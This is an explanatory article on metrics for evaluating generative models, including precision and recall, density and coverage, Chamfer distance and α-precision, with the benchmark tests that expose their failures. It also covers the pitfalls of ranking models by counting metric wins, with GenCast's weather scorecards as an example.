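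coverage = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[some yⱼ is in B(xᵢ)]

Density gives less weight to an outlier in the real data because a generated point near it usually lies in only one ball, while a generated point in a crowded region lies in several. Coverage uses only the balls around real points, so isolated generated points can't inflate it. The evaluator also needs to compute those balls only once for each dataset.

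In the example, 0.5 and 1.5 each lie in two real balls, while 9 and 15 each lie in one, so density is (2 + 2 + 1 + 1)/4 = 1.5. Coverage is 1 because every real ball contains a generated point. Without the outlier, 9 and 15 would lie in no ball, but density would fall only to 1, still an apparently perfect score, because 0.5 and 1.5 are each counted twice.

Unlike precision, density can exceed 1. Its expected value is exactly 1 when the real and generated distributions are identical, but an expected value of 1 does not imply that they are identical. *A Unifying Information-theoretic Perspective on Evaluating Generative Models* (Fox, Swarup and Adiga, 2025) shows that density estimates the average, over the real data, of the model's probability density divided by the real one. That average is 1 for any model that stays within the real support, however it distributes probability there. Density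 therefore tends towards 1 for all such models as the sample sizes grow, provided k also grows, but more slowly.

The expected coverage for identical distributions is

1 − (N − 1)⋯(N − k) / ((M + N − 1)⋯(M + N − k))

For large samples of equal size, a perfect model's expected coverage is close to 1 − 1/2^k. If the real and generated points are pooled, a real point's ball contains no generated point exactly when its k nearest neighbours in the pool are all real. Each neighbour is equally likely to be real or generated, so this happens with probability close to 1/2^k. Expected coverage is therefore about 0.5 with k = 1 and 0.97 with k = 5. Naeem and colleagues chose k = 5 and 10,000 samples so that a perfect model would score above 0.95.

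With four real points, four generated points and k = 1, the formula gives an expected coverage of 1 − 3/7, or about 0.57. The generated points in the example have a coverage of 1, which is higher than a perfect model would get on average.

A perfect model does not score 1 on precision and recall either, and no simple formula gives the score it should get. Vashist and colleagues used k = 1 in their 2026 benchmark. In a separate test with k = 1 on Inception features, real photographs scored about 0.5 on both metrics, so the models' low precision and recall in the benchmark are partly a result of using k = 1.

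### Variants of the same idea

Several later pairs of metrics keep the balls but change how they count points. *Emergent Asymmetry of Precision and Recall for Measuring Fidelity and Diversity* (2023) shows that, in high dimensions, two models equally far from the real data can get very different precision and recall. Its remedy is to run each test in both directions and keep the lower result. Symmetric precision is the lower of precision and the fraction of generated points whose own ball contains a real point. Symmetric recall is the lower of recall and coverage. Both symmetric scores are 1 in the example.

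Cheema and Urner introduced precision cover and recall cover in 2023. Both metrics count a ball only if it contains several points from the other set. Fox and colleagues point out that coverage is the special case of recall cover in which one point is enough.

*Probabilistic Precision and Recall* (Park and Kim, 2023) replaces the yes-or-no test with a probability that falls with distance. Every real point gets the same radius R, a constant times the average distance from a real point to its k-th nearest neighbour. A real point at distance d from a generated point contributes a probability p = 1 − d/R, or 0 if d is more than R. The generated point's score is 1 − Π(1 − p), with the product taken over all real points, and probabilistic precision is the average score of the generated points. Probabilistic recall swaps the real and generated sets.

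Park and Kim set a to 1.2 and k to 4. With k = 1 instead, the real points in the example have an average neighbour distance of 2.75, so R is 1.2 × 2.75 = 3.3. The generated points 0.5 and 1.5 score 0.99 each, 9 scores 0.70 and 15 scores 0, so probabilistic precision is 0.67. Probabilistic recall is 0.92. Sharing one radius limits the outlier's influence, though the outlier still increases R by raising the average distance.

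Researchers have also fixed problems with density and coverage. For example, *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025) divides its version of density by the real data's score to make the result easier to interpret.

### Chamfer distance

Vashist and colleagues measured distances between the real and generated sets directly instead of using balls. Chamfer-Fidelity is the average distance from a generated point to its nearest real point, and Chamfer-Coverage is the average distance from a real point to its nearest generated point. Lower is better for both.

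Chamfer-Fidelity = (1/M) Σⱼ minᵢ ‖yⱼ − xᵢ‖

Chamfer-Coverage = (1/N) Σᵢ minⱼ ‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖

A more general version averages the distances to the K nearest points instead of using only the nearest. In the example, the generated points are 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 5 from their nearest real points, so Chamfer-Fidelity is 7/4 = 1.75. The real points are 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1 from their nearest generated points, so Chamfer-Coverage is 2.5/4 = 0.625. The generated point at 15 accounts for most of the Chamfer-Fidelity score, even though it counted fully toward precision.

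The outlier's effect is clearer if the generated point at 9 moves to 17, which leaves no generated point closer than 5 to the outlier.

| Measure | Original points | With 9 moved to 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1 | 1 |
| Recall | 1 | 0.75 |
| Density | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Coverage | 1 | 1 |
| Symmetric precision | 1 | 0.5 |
| Symmetric recall | 1 | 0.75 |
| Probabilistic precision | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| Probabilistic recall | 0.92 | 0.61 |
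| Chamfer-Fidelity (lower is better) | 1.75 | 3.25 |
| Chamfer-Coverage (lower is better) | 0.625 | 1.625 |

Precision, density and coverage stay the same because 17 is still inside the outlier's ball. Recall and symmetric precision fall because 15 and 17 are now close neighbours with small balls that don't reach 10. Both Chamfer distances increase.

The problem does not depend on an outlier, though four points on a line are an extreme case and a larger k would reduce the effect of any single point. Vashist and colleagues used two different pentagons as the real and generated sets. With k = 1, precision, recall, coverage and both symmetric scores were all 1, while density was 2.5.

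Chamfer distance scores have no fixed scale. They depend on the units of the encoder's features, and real data does not score zero. When different real ImageNet photographs were compared with one another on Inception features, their Chamfer-Fidelity was about 10.6. A Chamfer distance therefore needs a real-data baseline for comparison. The average alone may not show whether every sample is slightly off or a few are very far off, but an evaluator can check the individual distances.

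### Precision and recall for typical samples

The ball-based pairs don't distinguish typical real examples from rare ones in judging whether a generated point is realistic, except that density gives extra credit in crowded regions. *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (Alaa, van Breugel and colleagues, 2021) builds in this distinction by defining the α-support of a distribution as the smallest region that holds a fraction α of its probability. For a bell curve, the 0.5-support is the central interval that holds half the probability.

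α-precision is the probability that a generated sample falls within the α-support of the real data. β-recall is the probability that a real example falls within the β-support of the model.

P_α = Pr(generated sample is in the real α-support)

R_β = Pr(real example is in the model's β-support)

Both become ordinary precision and recall at α = β = 1. If the two distributions are identical, half of the generated samples fall in the middle half of the real data, 90% fall in the middle 90%, and so on. P_α then equals α and R_β equals β at every level. Alaa and colleagues prove that this happens only when the distributions are identical, so any deviation in either curve counts against the model. Their summary scores average the size of the deviation:

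integrated α-precision = 1 − 2∫₀¹ |P_α − α| dα

integrated β-recall = 1 − 2∫₀¹ |R_β − β| dβ

The largest possible average deviation is ½, so each score runs from 0 to 1.

Taking the absolute value discards the direction of the error. For example, the narrow and wide models of dog size have standard deviations of 0.5 and 2, while real dogs have 1. The middle half of the real data holds 82% of the narrow model's samples but only 26% of the wide model's, so the curves show which model's samples are too concentrated and which are too spread out. But by these definitions both models get an integrated α-precision of 0.59 and an integrated β-recall of 0.59, so those scores don't distinguish them.

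In practice, evaluators have to estimate the supports from samples. Alaa and colleagues train a network that maps the real data into a sphere, then use distance from the centre to measure how typical a point is. For β-recall, they keep the fraction β of generated samples nearest the centre of the generated data and check whether each real point has one of these samples within its nearest-neighbour ball. The estimate is close to coverage computed without the less typical generated samples, so it may not match the theoretical values above.

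They also added a third score, authenticity, because a model that copies its training data can score high on both fidelity and diversity. A generated sample counts as inauthentic if it is closer to some training example than that example is to any other training example. They applied all three scores to a 2020 competition for generating intensive-care records. The winning entry, which had simply added random noise to real records, did well on precision and recall but was among the least authentic of the 16 submissions.

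### Two meanings of diversity

Diversity scores can measure whether a model produces every kind of real example at all, or whether it produces them in the right proportions.

The model that draws 90% labradors and 10% poodles has an ideal recall of 1, because both breeds appear, but its recall at λ = 1 is 0.6, because its distribution and the real one share only 60% of their probability.

Coverage falls in between. With k = 5 and large samples of equal size, nearly every real labrador has a generated labrador in its ball. Generated poodles are only a fifth as common as real ones, so each near neighbour of a real poodle is real with probability 1/1.2. The five nearest are all real about 40% of the time, which leaves no generated poodle in the ball. Expected coverage is therefore about 0.6 for poodles and 0.99 for labradors, or 0.80 overall, compared with 0.97 for a perfect model.

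*CADMA* (2026) splits coverage to separate the two questions. The method pairs each generated sample with at most one nearby real example. Suppose there are five real labradors and five real poodles, and the model generates nine labradors and one poodle. If the generated poodle lies in the balls of all five real ones, coverage is 1. But only five generated labradors and one generated poodle can be paired, so "capacity-aware" coverage is 0.6. The remaining 0.4 becomes a separate score for mode dropping, which means the model leaves out or neglects part of the real data.

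It is also unclear whether a model that is too spread out should score high or low on diversity. Its samples reach every part of the real data, but few fall where real examples are most common. Räisä and colleagues accept either score, as long as the metric is consistent. In their tests, improved recall and probabilistic recall gave high scores, integrated β-recall gave low ones, and coverage was not consistently high or low.

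The choice between recall and coverage can matter a lot. In *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026), the ImageNet generators RQ-Transformer and StyleGAN-XL have similar recall (0.76 and 0.74) but very different coverage (0.59 and 0.96). One possible reason, which the scores alone can't confirm, is that RQ-Transformer's samples are scattered thinly enough to have large balls around them, which would raise recall while leaving many real photographs without a generated one nearby.

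Fox and colleagues divide diversity differently, into variety between classes and variety within them. A model that generates cars might leave out pickup trucks, or it might include them but make them all look much the same. Coverage can miss the second fault, because a tight group of generated samples in the middle of a class may lie inside the balls of many real examples. Fox and colleagues therefore use one score for how well the generated samples represent the real data and another for how spread out the generated samples are.

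Whether a generative model must match the real proportions depends on how its samples will be used. Someone who wants rare cases for training a detector may only need enough of each kind, because they can rebalance the training set afterwards. Someone who wants synthetic patient records to stand in for a real population needs the right proportions. Alaa and colleagues tested this second use on the records of 99,557 Covid patients in Brazil. For each of four generators, they trained a model on synthetic records to predict deaths, then tested it on real patients. They measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.55 when trained on records from the generator with the best ordinary precision, and 0.79 when trained on records from the one with the best integrated α-precision.

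## How far the paired measures can be trusted

Scoring fidelity and diversity separately helps only if each score rises and falls with the property it is named after. To test this, Räisä and colleagues collected failures that earlier papers had reported, usually for one or two metrics at a time, and turned each into a simple experiment. They added some experiments of their own and tested six pairs of metrics on all of them.

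### Six requirements

They start from a list of what any metric for generated data should offer, in no order of priority.

| Requirement | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Purpose | The metric measures something of direct practical interest, gives interpretable information about how generated data differ from real data, or stands in for something impractical to measure, such as human judgement |
| Hyperparameters | It has few settings, with clear effects |
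| Data | It does not need more real examples than the problem offers; the researchers set the limit at 1,000 |
| Bounds | It has a clear lowest and highest value |
| Invariance | Changes that don't affect quality, such as a column's units, don't affect the score |
| Computation | It runs in reasonable time |

Fidelity and diversity metrics are meant to be interpretable. A metric can have an adjustable setting as long as the setting has a standard value, because researchers then can't tune it until they like the result.

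The researchers left out one topology-based pair because it took too long to compute. It had not finished scoring 1,000 two-dimensional points after half an hour on a laptop, while improved precision, improved recall, density and coverage together took less than a tenth of a second. The researchers also left out precision-recall curves because most papers report single numbers.

### Thirty tests for each metric

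The fifteen experiments use artificial distributions, mostly bell curves, so the researchers know the right answer in advance. In the simplest one, they slide the generated bell curve from far left of the real one to far right of it. Every metric should be low at both ends and high in the middle, where the two curves coincide.

A program averages each metric over ten repeats and decides whether it passes using two main kinds of criteria. The purpose criterion concerns the shape of the result. For the sliding curve, the score in the middle must be at least 0.2 above the score at each end and within 0.1 of the highest score anywhere. The bounds criterion concerns the values themselves, which must be within 0.05 of 0 at the ends and within 0.05 of 1 in the middle. If an experiment has several versions, such as 1, 8 and 64 dimensions, the metric must pass in all of them.

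Most experiments produce one result for purpose and one for bounds. A few produce results for the other requirements, including two experiments that vary the number of points. Each metric therefore has 30 results, and these are the passes in the two tables that Räisä and colleagues published:

| Pair | Fidelity metric | Diversity metric |
|---|---|---|
| Improved precision and recall | 11 | 9 |
| Density and coverage | 18 | 13 |
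| Integrated α-precision and β-recall | 11 | 9 |
| Precision cover and recall cover | 10 | 13 |
| Symmetric precision and recall | 10 | 9 |
| Probabilistic precision and recall | 13 | 10 |

The fidelity metrics passed 73 of 180 tests and the diversity metrics 63 of 180, or 38% overall. Together they passed 71 of the 168 purpose tests and 51 of the 156 bounds tests. All twelve metrics passed the purpose test for the sliding curve, and passed it again when the researchers added an identical column with extreme values to both datasets. All twelve failed the same seven of the 30 tests. No metric passed more than nine of the 14 purpose tests, so missing exact values doesn't fully explain the low totals.

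The totals are not a ranking of the metrics, because some tests will be irrelevant to any given user. Seeing how particular failures happen is more useful.

### Losing part of the data

In one pair of experiments, the real and generated data start with the same ten clusters of equal size, called modes. The sequential version deletes nine of the generated clusters one at a time, while the simultaneous version shrinks all nine together until only one cluster is left. The number of generated points stays at 1,000. Every generated point still comes from a real cluster, so fidelity should stay constant while diversity falls.

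Integrated α-precision, precision cover and symmetric precision failed to stay flat in both versions. Symmetric precision falls because the generated points crowd together. Once all 1,000 sit in a cluster that contains only 100 real points, the balls around them become small, and many no longer contain a real point. The score therefore falls even though none of the samples is unrealistic. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* reports a similar experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, in which both precision cover and symmetric precision moved as nine of the classes disappeared.

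Among the diversity metrics, improved recall passed the sequential version and failed the simultaneous one. When only a handful of generated points remain in a cluster, the balls around them are large and can still cover most of the real points there. Recall can therefore stay high until the cluster is almost empty.

Vashist and colleagues found the same weakness using real ImageNet photographs as the generated set. They raised the share of 100 classes from 10% of the set to 90%, leaving 10% for the other 900 classes. Recall rose slightly, from 0.711 to 0.740, when it should have fallen or stayed the same. When they removed classes completely, recall fell as it should, reaching 0.362 with 100 classes left.

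One can defend recall here, because its ideal version does not depend on proportions. By that definition the fault is in the test, which treats proportions as part of diversity. Even so, the name "recall" will mislead a reader who takes it to mean that the model represents the whole dataset.

### One wrong column among a thousand

Another experiment resembles a table in which the generator gets one column badly wrong and all the others right. Each column follows a standard bell curve, except that the generated values in the first column are 6 higher on average. The real and generated values hardly overlap in that column, so every metric should be close to 0. The researchers then add between 1 and 1,000 correct columns.

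The squared distance between two rows is the sum of the squared differences in each column. A correct column contributes 2 on average, and the wrong column contributes 38 when one row is real and the other is generated.

| Correct columns | Squared distance between two real rows | Squared distance between a real and a generated row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 40 |
| 10 | 22 | 58 |
| 100 | 202 | 238 |
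| 1,000 | 2,002 | 2,038 |

With one correct column, the generated rows are far outside every real ball. With 1,000 correct columns, the gap of 36 is less than half the standard deviation of the squared distances, which is about 90. The variation in the correct columns hides the error in the wrong one, so many generated rows land inside the balls by chance.

All twelve metrics failed the purpose test. Integrated α-precision and β-recall came closest to passing it, and both passed the bounds test. Räisä and colleagues suggest that these two did better because they first train a network on the real data, and that network learned features in which the wrong column still stood out. The other ten metrics measure straight-line distance on the columns themselves.

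The result matters most for wide tables. Plotting each column of a table separately would reveal the error at once. For images, an encoder should lessen the problem, but if only a few of its features respond to a fault, the other features can still mask it.

### Spheres inside spheres

The strangest failures come from an experiment in which the real and generated points lie on the surfaces of two spheres with the same centre. The real sphere has radius 1, and the generated sphere has a radius between 0.1 and 1.9. The surfaces touch only when the radii are equal, so a metric should give low scores at both ends of that range.

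In 128 dimensions, two random points on the real sphere are nearly always about 1.41 apart, because the lines from the centre to them are almost at right angles. Among 1,000 real points, even a point's fifth-nearest neighbour is about 1.2 away, so the ball around each real point has roughly that radius. A generated point on the tiny sphere is about 1 away from every real point, so it lies inside every real ball. Precision and coverage are both 1, although the model has produced nothing that resembles the real data.

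Generated points on the large sphere are about 2.1 from a typical real point and outside all the balls around real points, so precision is correctly 0. Recall fails in the opposite case, giving 1 for the large sphere because the balls around the generated points have a radius of over 2 and contain the real points. The balls around points on the tiny sphere are too small to contain any real points, so recall there is 0.

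Symmetric precision and recall each take the lower of two scores that go wrong in opposite directions, so one of the two scores is always close to 0. They were the only metrics to pass both the purpose and bounds tests here, while integrated α-precision passed only the purpose test of the two. But the symmetric pair, which its inventors designed for this problem, passed only 10 and 9 of the 30 tests.

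### A density of 200

Density passed more tests than any other metric, but it also shows most clearly why Räisä and colleagues trust no metric for absolute evaluation. A perfect model should have a density of about 1. In high dimensions, the researchers got values of around 200, both on the spheres and when the generated bell curve was much narrower than the real one.

The figure of 200 follows from the definition. With 1,000 real points and k = 5, a generated point that lies in every ball contributes 1,000/5 = 200, and every generated point on the tiny sphere does.

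The narrow bell curve works the same way. In 64 dimensions, real points lie about 8 from the centre but about 11 from one another, and even their near neighbours are about 9 away. Generated points packed around the centre therefore fall inside the balls around most real points.

A milder version of this occurs with real generators. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* gives the densities of 13 generators trained on CIFAR-10. The highest, 2.47, is for ResFlow, an older model, while the best diffusion models score about 0.65. Of the 50,000 real pictures, 48,373 had no ResFlow images in their balls, while four had more than 10,000 each. Those four are unusual pictures, such as a ship that is almost entirely grey and a cat lying on an object of its own colour, and they are so far from other pictures that their balls are enormous. Limiting the size of the balls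 reduced ResFlow's score to 0.00.

The five generators with the highest densities all ended up at 0.00 or 0.01 after the full correction. In this case density also failed at relative evaluation, because it ranked the worst models highest.

### Two pentagons

Vashist and colleagues use two pentagons to show how almost every metric can give a perfect score to a wrong answer. The real set is the five corners of a regular pentagon, each 1 from the centre. The generated set is the centre plus the five corners of a second pentagon, turned by 36 degrees and enlarged by a factor of about 1.12.

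With k = 1, each real ball has radius 1.18, the distance to the next corner. The centre is 1 from every real corner, so it lies in all five balls. Each generated corner is 0.66 from the two nearest real corners and lies in two balls. Density is therefore (5 + 5 × 2)/6 = 2.5, while the other ball-based scores are all 1. Both sets have the same mean, and the enlargement gives them the same covariance, so the Fréchet distance is 0.

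Chamfer-Fidelity is 0.72 and Chamfer-Coverage is 0.66. The researchers count these nonzero values in favour of their measure, but two random samples from the same distribution would also be some distance apart. The real corners are 1.18 from their own nearest neighbours, so anyone using that spacing as a real-data baseline would judge the generated set an excellent match. No measure can do much better with so few points, and the example mainly shows that a perfect score from ball-based metrics guarantees little.

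### Noisy photographs

Their image test used 5,000 photographs from LAION-5B, a large collection of web images. The researchers compressed each photograph with an image model's encoder, added random noise to the compressed version, and turned it back into a picture with the model's decoder. The damage was clearly visible at the highest noise level. They treated the clean photographs as real and the damaged ones as generated, using DINOv2 features and k = 3.

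| Noise level | Precision | Recall | Density | Coverage | Chamfer-Fidelity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.21 | 1.00 | 31.38 |
| 0.15 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.22 | 1.00 | 32.60 |
| 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.21 | 0.99 | 34.11 |
| 0.225 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.18 | 0.99 | 34.96 |

The ball-based metrics hardly moved, while Chamfer-Fidelity worsened steadily. On ImageNet photographs with Inception features, the ball-based metrics did respond a little, with precision falling from 1.00 to 0.96 and density from 1.13 to 0.93.

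The test puts the ball-based metrics at a disadvantage because the reference set contains the original of every damaged picture. A damaged copy only has to stay within its original's ball, whereas a generator's pictures normally have no original in the reference set. But this feature of the test also weakens the case for Chamfer distance. In a separate experiment with the same encoder and k, fresh undamaged ImageNet photographs had a Chamfer-Fidelity of 11.21, while the most heavily damaged copies had a better score of 10.57. Chamfer distance ordered the noise levels correctly, but it rated noisy copies above new photographs.

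### Odd orders among real generators

In their ImageNet benchmark, Vashist and colleagues point to several places where precision or recall orders models strangely.

| Generator | Precision | Recall | FD-DINOv2 (lower is better) | Chamfer-Fidelity (lower) | Chamfer-Coverage (lower) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN | 0.12 | 0.06 | 743.29 | 81.82 | 70.67 |
| Drifting-L | 0.13 | 0.31 | 213.14 | 68.96 | 57.05 |
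| DiT-XL/2 (250 steps) | 0.26 | 0.35 | 108.55 | 58.00 | 53.91 |
| IMM (1 step) | 0.09 | 0.38 | 384.37 | 80.50 | 59.99 |
| IMM (2 steps) | 0.13 | 0.45 | 230.07 | 72.10 | 56.95 |
| IMM (4 steps) | 0.16 | 0.45 | 163.24 | 67.01 | 55.63 |
| IMM (8 steps) | 0.19 | 0.44 | 128.80 | 63.62 | 54.89 |

Precision puts BigGAN, a GAN from 2018, level with Drifting-L, a 2026 model that is far ahead on every other measure, including FID (1.24 against 6.67 for BigGAN). The other measures agree, which is convincing evidence that precision fails here. A model with low recall, like BigGAN, could still deserve high precision if its pictures were realistic, but Chamfer-Fidelity suggests that BigGAN's are not.

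The recall results are more debatable. IMM, a generator that can work in one step or several, has its highest recall at 2 and 4 steps, above every other model in the benchmark. The researchers find this counterintuitive because more steps normally improve the pictures. But better pictures need not be more varied, and recall drops only from 0.45 to 0.44 at 8 steps. It is harder to explain why one-step IMM has higher recall than DiT-XL/2 despite scoring much worse on Chamfer-Coverage. The reason may again be large balls around widely scattered samples.

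None of this shows that Chamfer distance ranks the models correctly. When two measures of diversity disagree, either at least one is wrong or they measure different things, and the disagreement doesn't show which.

### When fidelity and diversity agree

A model can score better than another on both fidelity and diversity and still be the wrong choice. Ismail Fawaz (2024) describes such a case in *Deep Learning For Time Series Analysis With Application On Human Motion*.

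The data are recordings of people doing five rehabilitation exercises, each scored by a clinician. Such recordings are scarce, so the thesis creates extra ones to train a network that predicts the clinician's score. One method adds a little random noise to every recorded movement. The other aligns a recording in time with its most similar neighbour and averages the two, giving the neighbour half the weight of the original. The thesis also tests averages over up to five neighbours.

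Ismail Fawaz scored the new recordings with FID, adapted to movements, and with average pair distance. Average pair distance is the mean distance between randomly paired samples, and it should be close to its value for real data. In exercise 1, the FID was 0.07 for the noisy copies and 1.94 for the averaged movements. The average pair distance was 6.09 for the real recordings, 6.05 for the noisy copies and 5.21 for the averaged movements. The noisy copies scored better on both measures in all five exercises.

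To the eye, the noisy movements look unrealistic, while the averaged ones keep the timing of the original and borrow features such as the other patient's height. The networks trained on the extended data mostly favoured the averages as well:

| Exercise | FID, noisy copies | FID, averages | Prediction error, no extra data | Prediction error, noisy copies | Prediction error, averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
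| 1 | 0.07 | 1.94 | 0.206 | 0.186 | 0.167 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 4.12 | 0.202 | 0.172 | 0.175 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 2.28 | 0.204 | 0.203 | 0.182 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 4.19 | 0.184 | 0.185 | 0.141 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 3.39 | 0.224 | 0.229 | 0.208 |

The prediction error is the average gap between the predicted and the true score. The averages gave a lower error than the noisy copies in four exercises out of five, and in exercises 4 and 5 the noisy copies did not help. The errors vary a lot between test groups, with standard deviations of 0.03 to 0.08, so no single comparison is decisive. But the noisy copies have a much better FID in every exercise, and the prediction results show no comparable advantage.

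Both metrics take their features from the same network, which had learned to predict the clinician's score. Small noise barely changes those features, so a set of noisy copies has nearly the same mean and covariance as the real set, which gives a low FID, and nearly the same distances between points, which gives the right diversity. Agreement between metrics that share an encoder is weak evidence, because a fault that barely changes the encoder's features will barely change any of those metrics. A check that doesn't use the encoder, such as training a model on the data or watching the movements, is stronger evidence.

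### Are the tests fair?

Räisä and colleagues expected the objection that bell curves and spheres are nothing like real data. They reply that artificial data let them test one property at a time and know what the score should be. They also argue that a metric that fails in many simple settings is unlikely to work in complicated ones.

The mode-dropping tests are persuasive because the experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet show the same faults. Some of the other tests are less persuasive. One rounds values from a bell curve to whole numbers and checks whether the metrics can tell the rounded data from the original. All twelve metrics failed, but mostly when the values were spread so widely that rounding hardly changed them. Few users would care whether a generator produces an income of 40,000 or 40,000.3, and those who do can check for decimals.

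The metrics still do poorly when doubtful tests are removed. Without the seven results on which all twelve metrics failed, density passes 18 of the remaining 23 and the metrics as a group pass 49%. The results on the purpose tests also weaken the defense that ranking models doesn't require exact bounds.

A better objection is that an imperfect metric can still be useful. The researchers accept this, and they worry that reviewers might reject promising new metrics for failing a few tests. But they argue that users need to know which failures could occur in their own data. This is difficult because a real dataset may have outliers, rare groups and many irrelevant features all at once, and any one of these can spoil a score.

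### Clipped Density and Clipped Coverage

The ResFlow example suggests how to repair density. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* limits the influence of any one point in two ways. It cuts the radius of each real ball to the median radius if it is larger, and it allows each generated point to contribute at most 1:

raw score = (1/M) Σⱼ min( (1/k) Σᵢ 1[yⱼ is in the cut ball of xᵢ], 1 )

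Suppose k = 2 and there are three generated points, two of which each lie in three balls around real points, while the third is far from everything. Ordinary density is (1.5 + 1.5 + 0)/3 = 1, a perfect score despite the bad point. Limiting each point's contribution to 1 lowers the score to (1 + 1 + 0)/3, or about 0.67. Dividing by the score that the real data get against themselves, and capping the result at 1, gives Clipped Density.

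Clipped Coverage counts up to k generated points in each real ball, whereas ordinary coverage requires only one. A formula for the expected score then rescales the result so that replacing a fraction of perfect samples with junk lowers the score by that fraction. A score of 0.7 on either metric is meant to indicate that 30% of the samples are useless.

The paper reran the tests of Räisä and colleagues using their code. Its tables show that Clipped Density passed 19 of 30 tests and Clipped Coverage 14, compared with 17 for density and 13 for coverage in the same run. Seven results for the older metrics differed from the originals because the program used different random numbers each time it started. So a few passes and failures are borderline, but the overall pattern did not change.

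The paper disputes some of the failures. In 64 dimensions, Clipped Coverage scored 0.947 and 0.941 for identical distributions in two tests that required at least 0.95. In another experiment, the generator gradually adds five invented clusters to the five real ones while the number of points stays fixed. The real clusters are left with half as many generated points as they should have, so Clipped Coverage falls. This counts as a failure in the test, although a diversity metric that accounts for proportions should fall. Accepting all these objections would add at most four more passes.

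Both metrics still fail the tests with one wrong column, with spheres and with rounded numbers, so the improvement on the artificial tests is modest. The stronger evidence comes from real pictures, where the repair removed absurd density scores and both metrics had correlations above 0.8 with human error rates on three of four image collections. On the fourth, a set of faces, neither metric correlated significantly.

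The claim that the scores have an absolute meaning also needs care, because a model can get a full score on Clipped Density with pictures that don't pass for real. A guided version of DiT-XL/2, which steers strongly towards typical pictures of the requested class, scores 1.00 on ImageNet. Without the final cap it would score about 1.6, because the model avoids unusual pictures and so its output looks more typical than the real data. Yet in the experiment by Stein and colleagues, people trying to tell its pictures from real ones had an error rate of only 0.33, compared with 0.5 for pure guessing.

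### What Chamfer distance leaves open

Chamfer distance does not use balls, and it gave sensible results in several tests where recall did not. But it still measures straight-line distance between features, so some of the same problems remain. With one wrong column among a thousand, the average distance to the nearest real row would rise by only about 1%.

Chamfer-Fidelity and Chamfer-Coverage would both rate the tiny sphere above a perfect model, because both give better scores to smaller distances. In 128 dimensions, a real point is about 1.20 from its nearest neighbour among 1,000 others, whereas a point on the tiny sphere is about 0.98 from the nearest real point. The main benchmark of Vashist and colleagues rules out this particular case by scaling all features to the same length, but the supplementary results without scaling do not.

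They leave the choice of encoder to future work, and the Clipped Density paper also treats it as an open question. The encoder matters for the rehabilitation recordings, where neither repair would have helped, because a noisy copy that is very close to its original in feature space would score well on Clipped Density, Clipped Coverage and both Chamfer distances.

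## Counting how many metrics a model wins

Researchers who don't trust any single metric usually report several, but they still want to name a best model. A common way to choose one is to bold the best figure in each column of the results table and count each model's bold figures. The count is easy to check, and it seems to protect against the faults of individual metrics, because a bad metric is only one of six or eight.

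### Three ways to count

A win count can mean at least three things. The number of first places is the number of metrics on which a model beats every other model. Pairwise majority compares two models at a time, and the one ahead on more metrics wins. The mean win rate is the share of rivals a model beats on each metric, averaged over the metrics.

These counts can pick different winners. Suppose three models have these positions on seven metrics:

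| Position | Metrics 1 and 2 | Metric 3 | Metrics 4 and 5 | Metrics 6 and 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | A | A | B | C |
| Middle | B | C | C | B |
| Worst | C | B | A | A |

A has the most bold figures, with three first places to two each for B and C. But A comes last on the other four metrics, so B and C each beat it by four metrics to three. B also beats C by four to three, which makes B the majority winner. Although A has the most first places, it has the lowest mean win rate, at 43%, compared with 50% for C and 57% for B.

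A has the most first places only because B and C split the rest. Without C, B would be best on four metrics and A on three. Results tables often list several sizes of one generator, and these can split first places in the same way.

Counting first places also ignores every rank below first. In the ImageNet benchmark that Vashist and colleagues published in 2026, the two-step version of IMM gets a first place by tying for the highest recall. SiT-XL/2 with REPA, an addition to the generator's training, has no first places, yet it beats two-step IMM on the other five measures.

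*VOTE'N'RANK* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) applied voting rules to language-understanding leaderboards, to rank systems across tasks rather than metrics. On GLUE, a leaderboard of 30 systems, counting first places left 25 systems tied with at least one other. It also put the human baseline, the score that people got on the same tasks, in second place. Depending on the voting rule, the human baseline ranked up to 13 places higher than in the usual ranking by average score.

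The mean win rate always puts models in the same order as their average rank. With n models and no ties, the model in position r on a metric beats n − r of its n − 1 rivals. Averaging over metrics gives

mean win rate = (n − average rank) / (n − 1)

Voting theorists call this rule the Borda count.

### GenCast and its 1,320 targets

Some of the largest win counts come from weather forecasting. GenCast, a diffusion model from Google DeepMind, generates many possible versions of the next 15 days of global weather. In *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024), its developers compared 50 of these with the 50 in ENS, the leading operational forecast of this kind, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. GenCast was significantly better on 97.2% of 1,320 targets.

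The score behind each target is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), for which lower is better. If N forecasts x₁ to x_N predict a quantity whose true value turns out to be y, then

CRPS = (1/N) Σₙ |xₙ − y| − (1/(2N²)) Σₙ Σₘ |xₙ − xₘ|

The first term is the average error, and the second lowers the score when the forecasts are spread out. Suppose the temperature turns out to be 13 degrees. Forecasts of 10 and 14 have an average error of 2 and a spread term of 1, so their CRPS is 1. Two forecasts of 11 have the same average error but no spread, so their CRPS is 2.

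A target is one weather variable at one height and one lead time (how far ahead the forecast looks). The scorecards cover five variables at eight heights and four more at the surface, which makes 44 combinations. Each has 30 lead times at 12-hour intervals, for a total of 1,320 targets. An earlier version of the study, *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023), reported the share as 97.4%.

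These targets are far from independent because, as Price and colleagues say, the weather variables depend on one another. A model that predicts the temperature well on day 5 will probably also predict it well half a day later, and all the targets come from forecasts for a single year, 2019. The number of targets also depends on the available data. GenCast forecasts 13 heights, but the public archive holds all 50 ENS forecasts for only eight of them. Including all 13 would have raised the number of targets to 2,070 without adding any days of weather.

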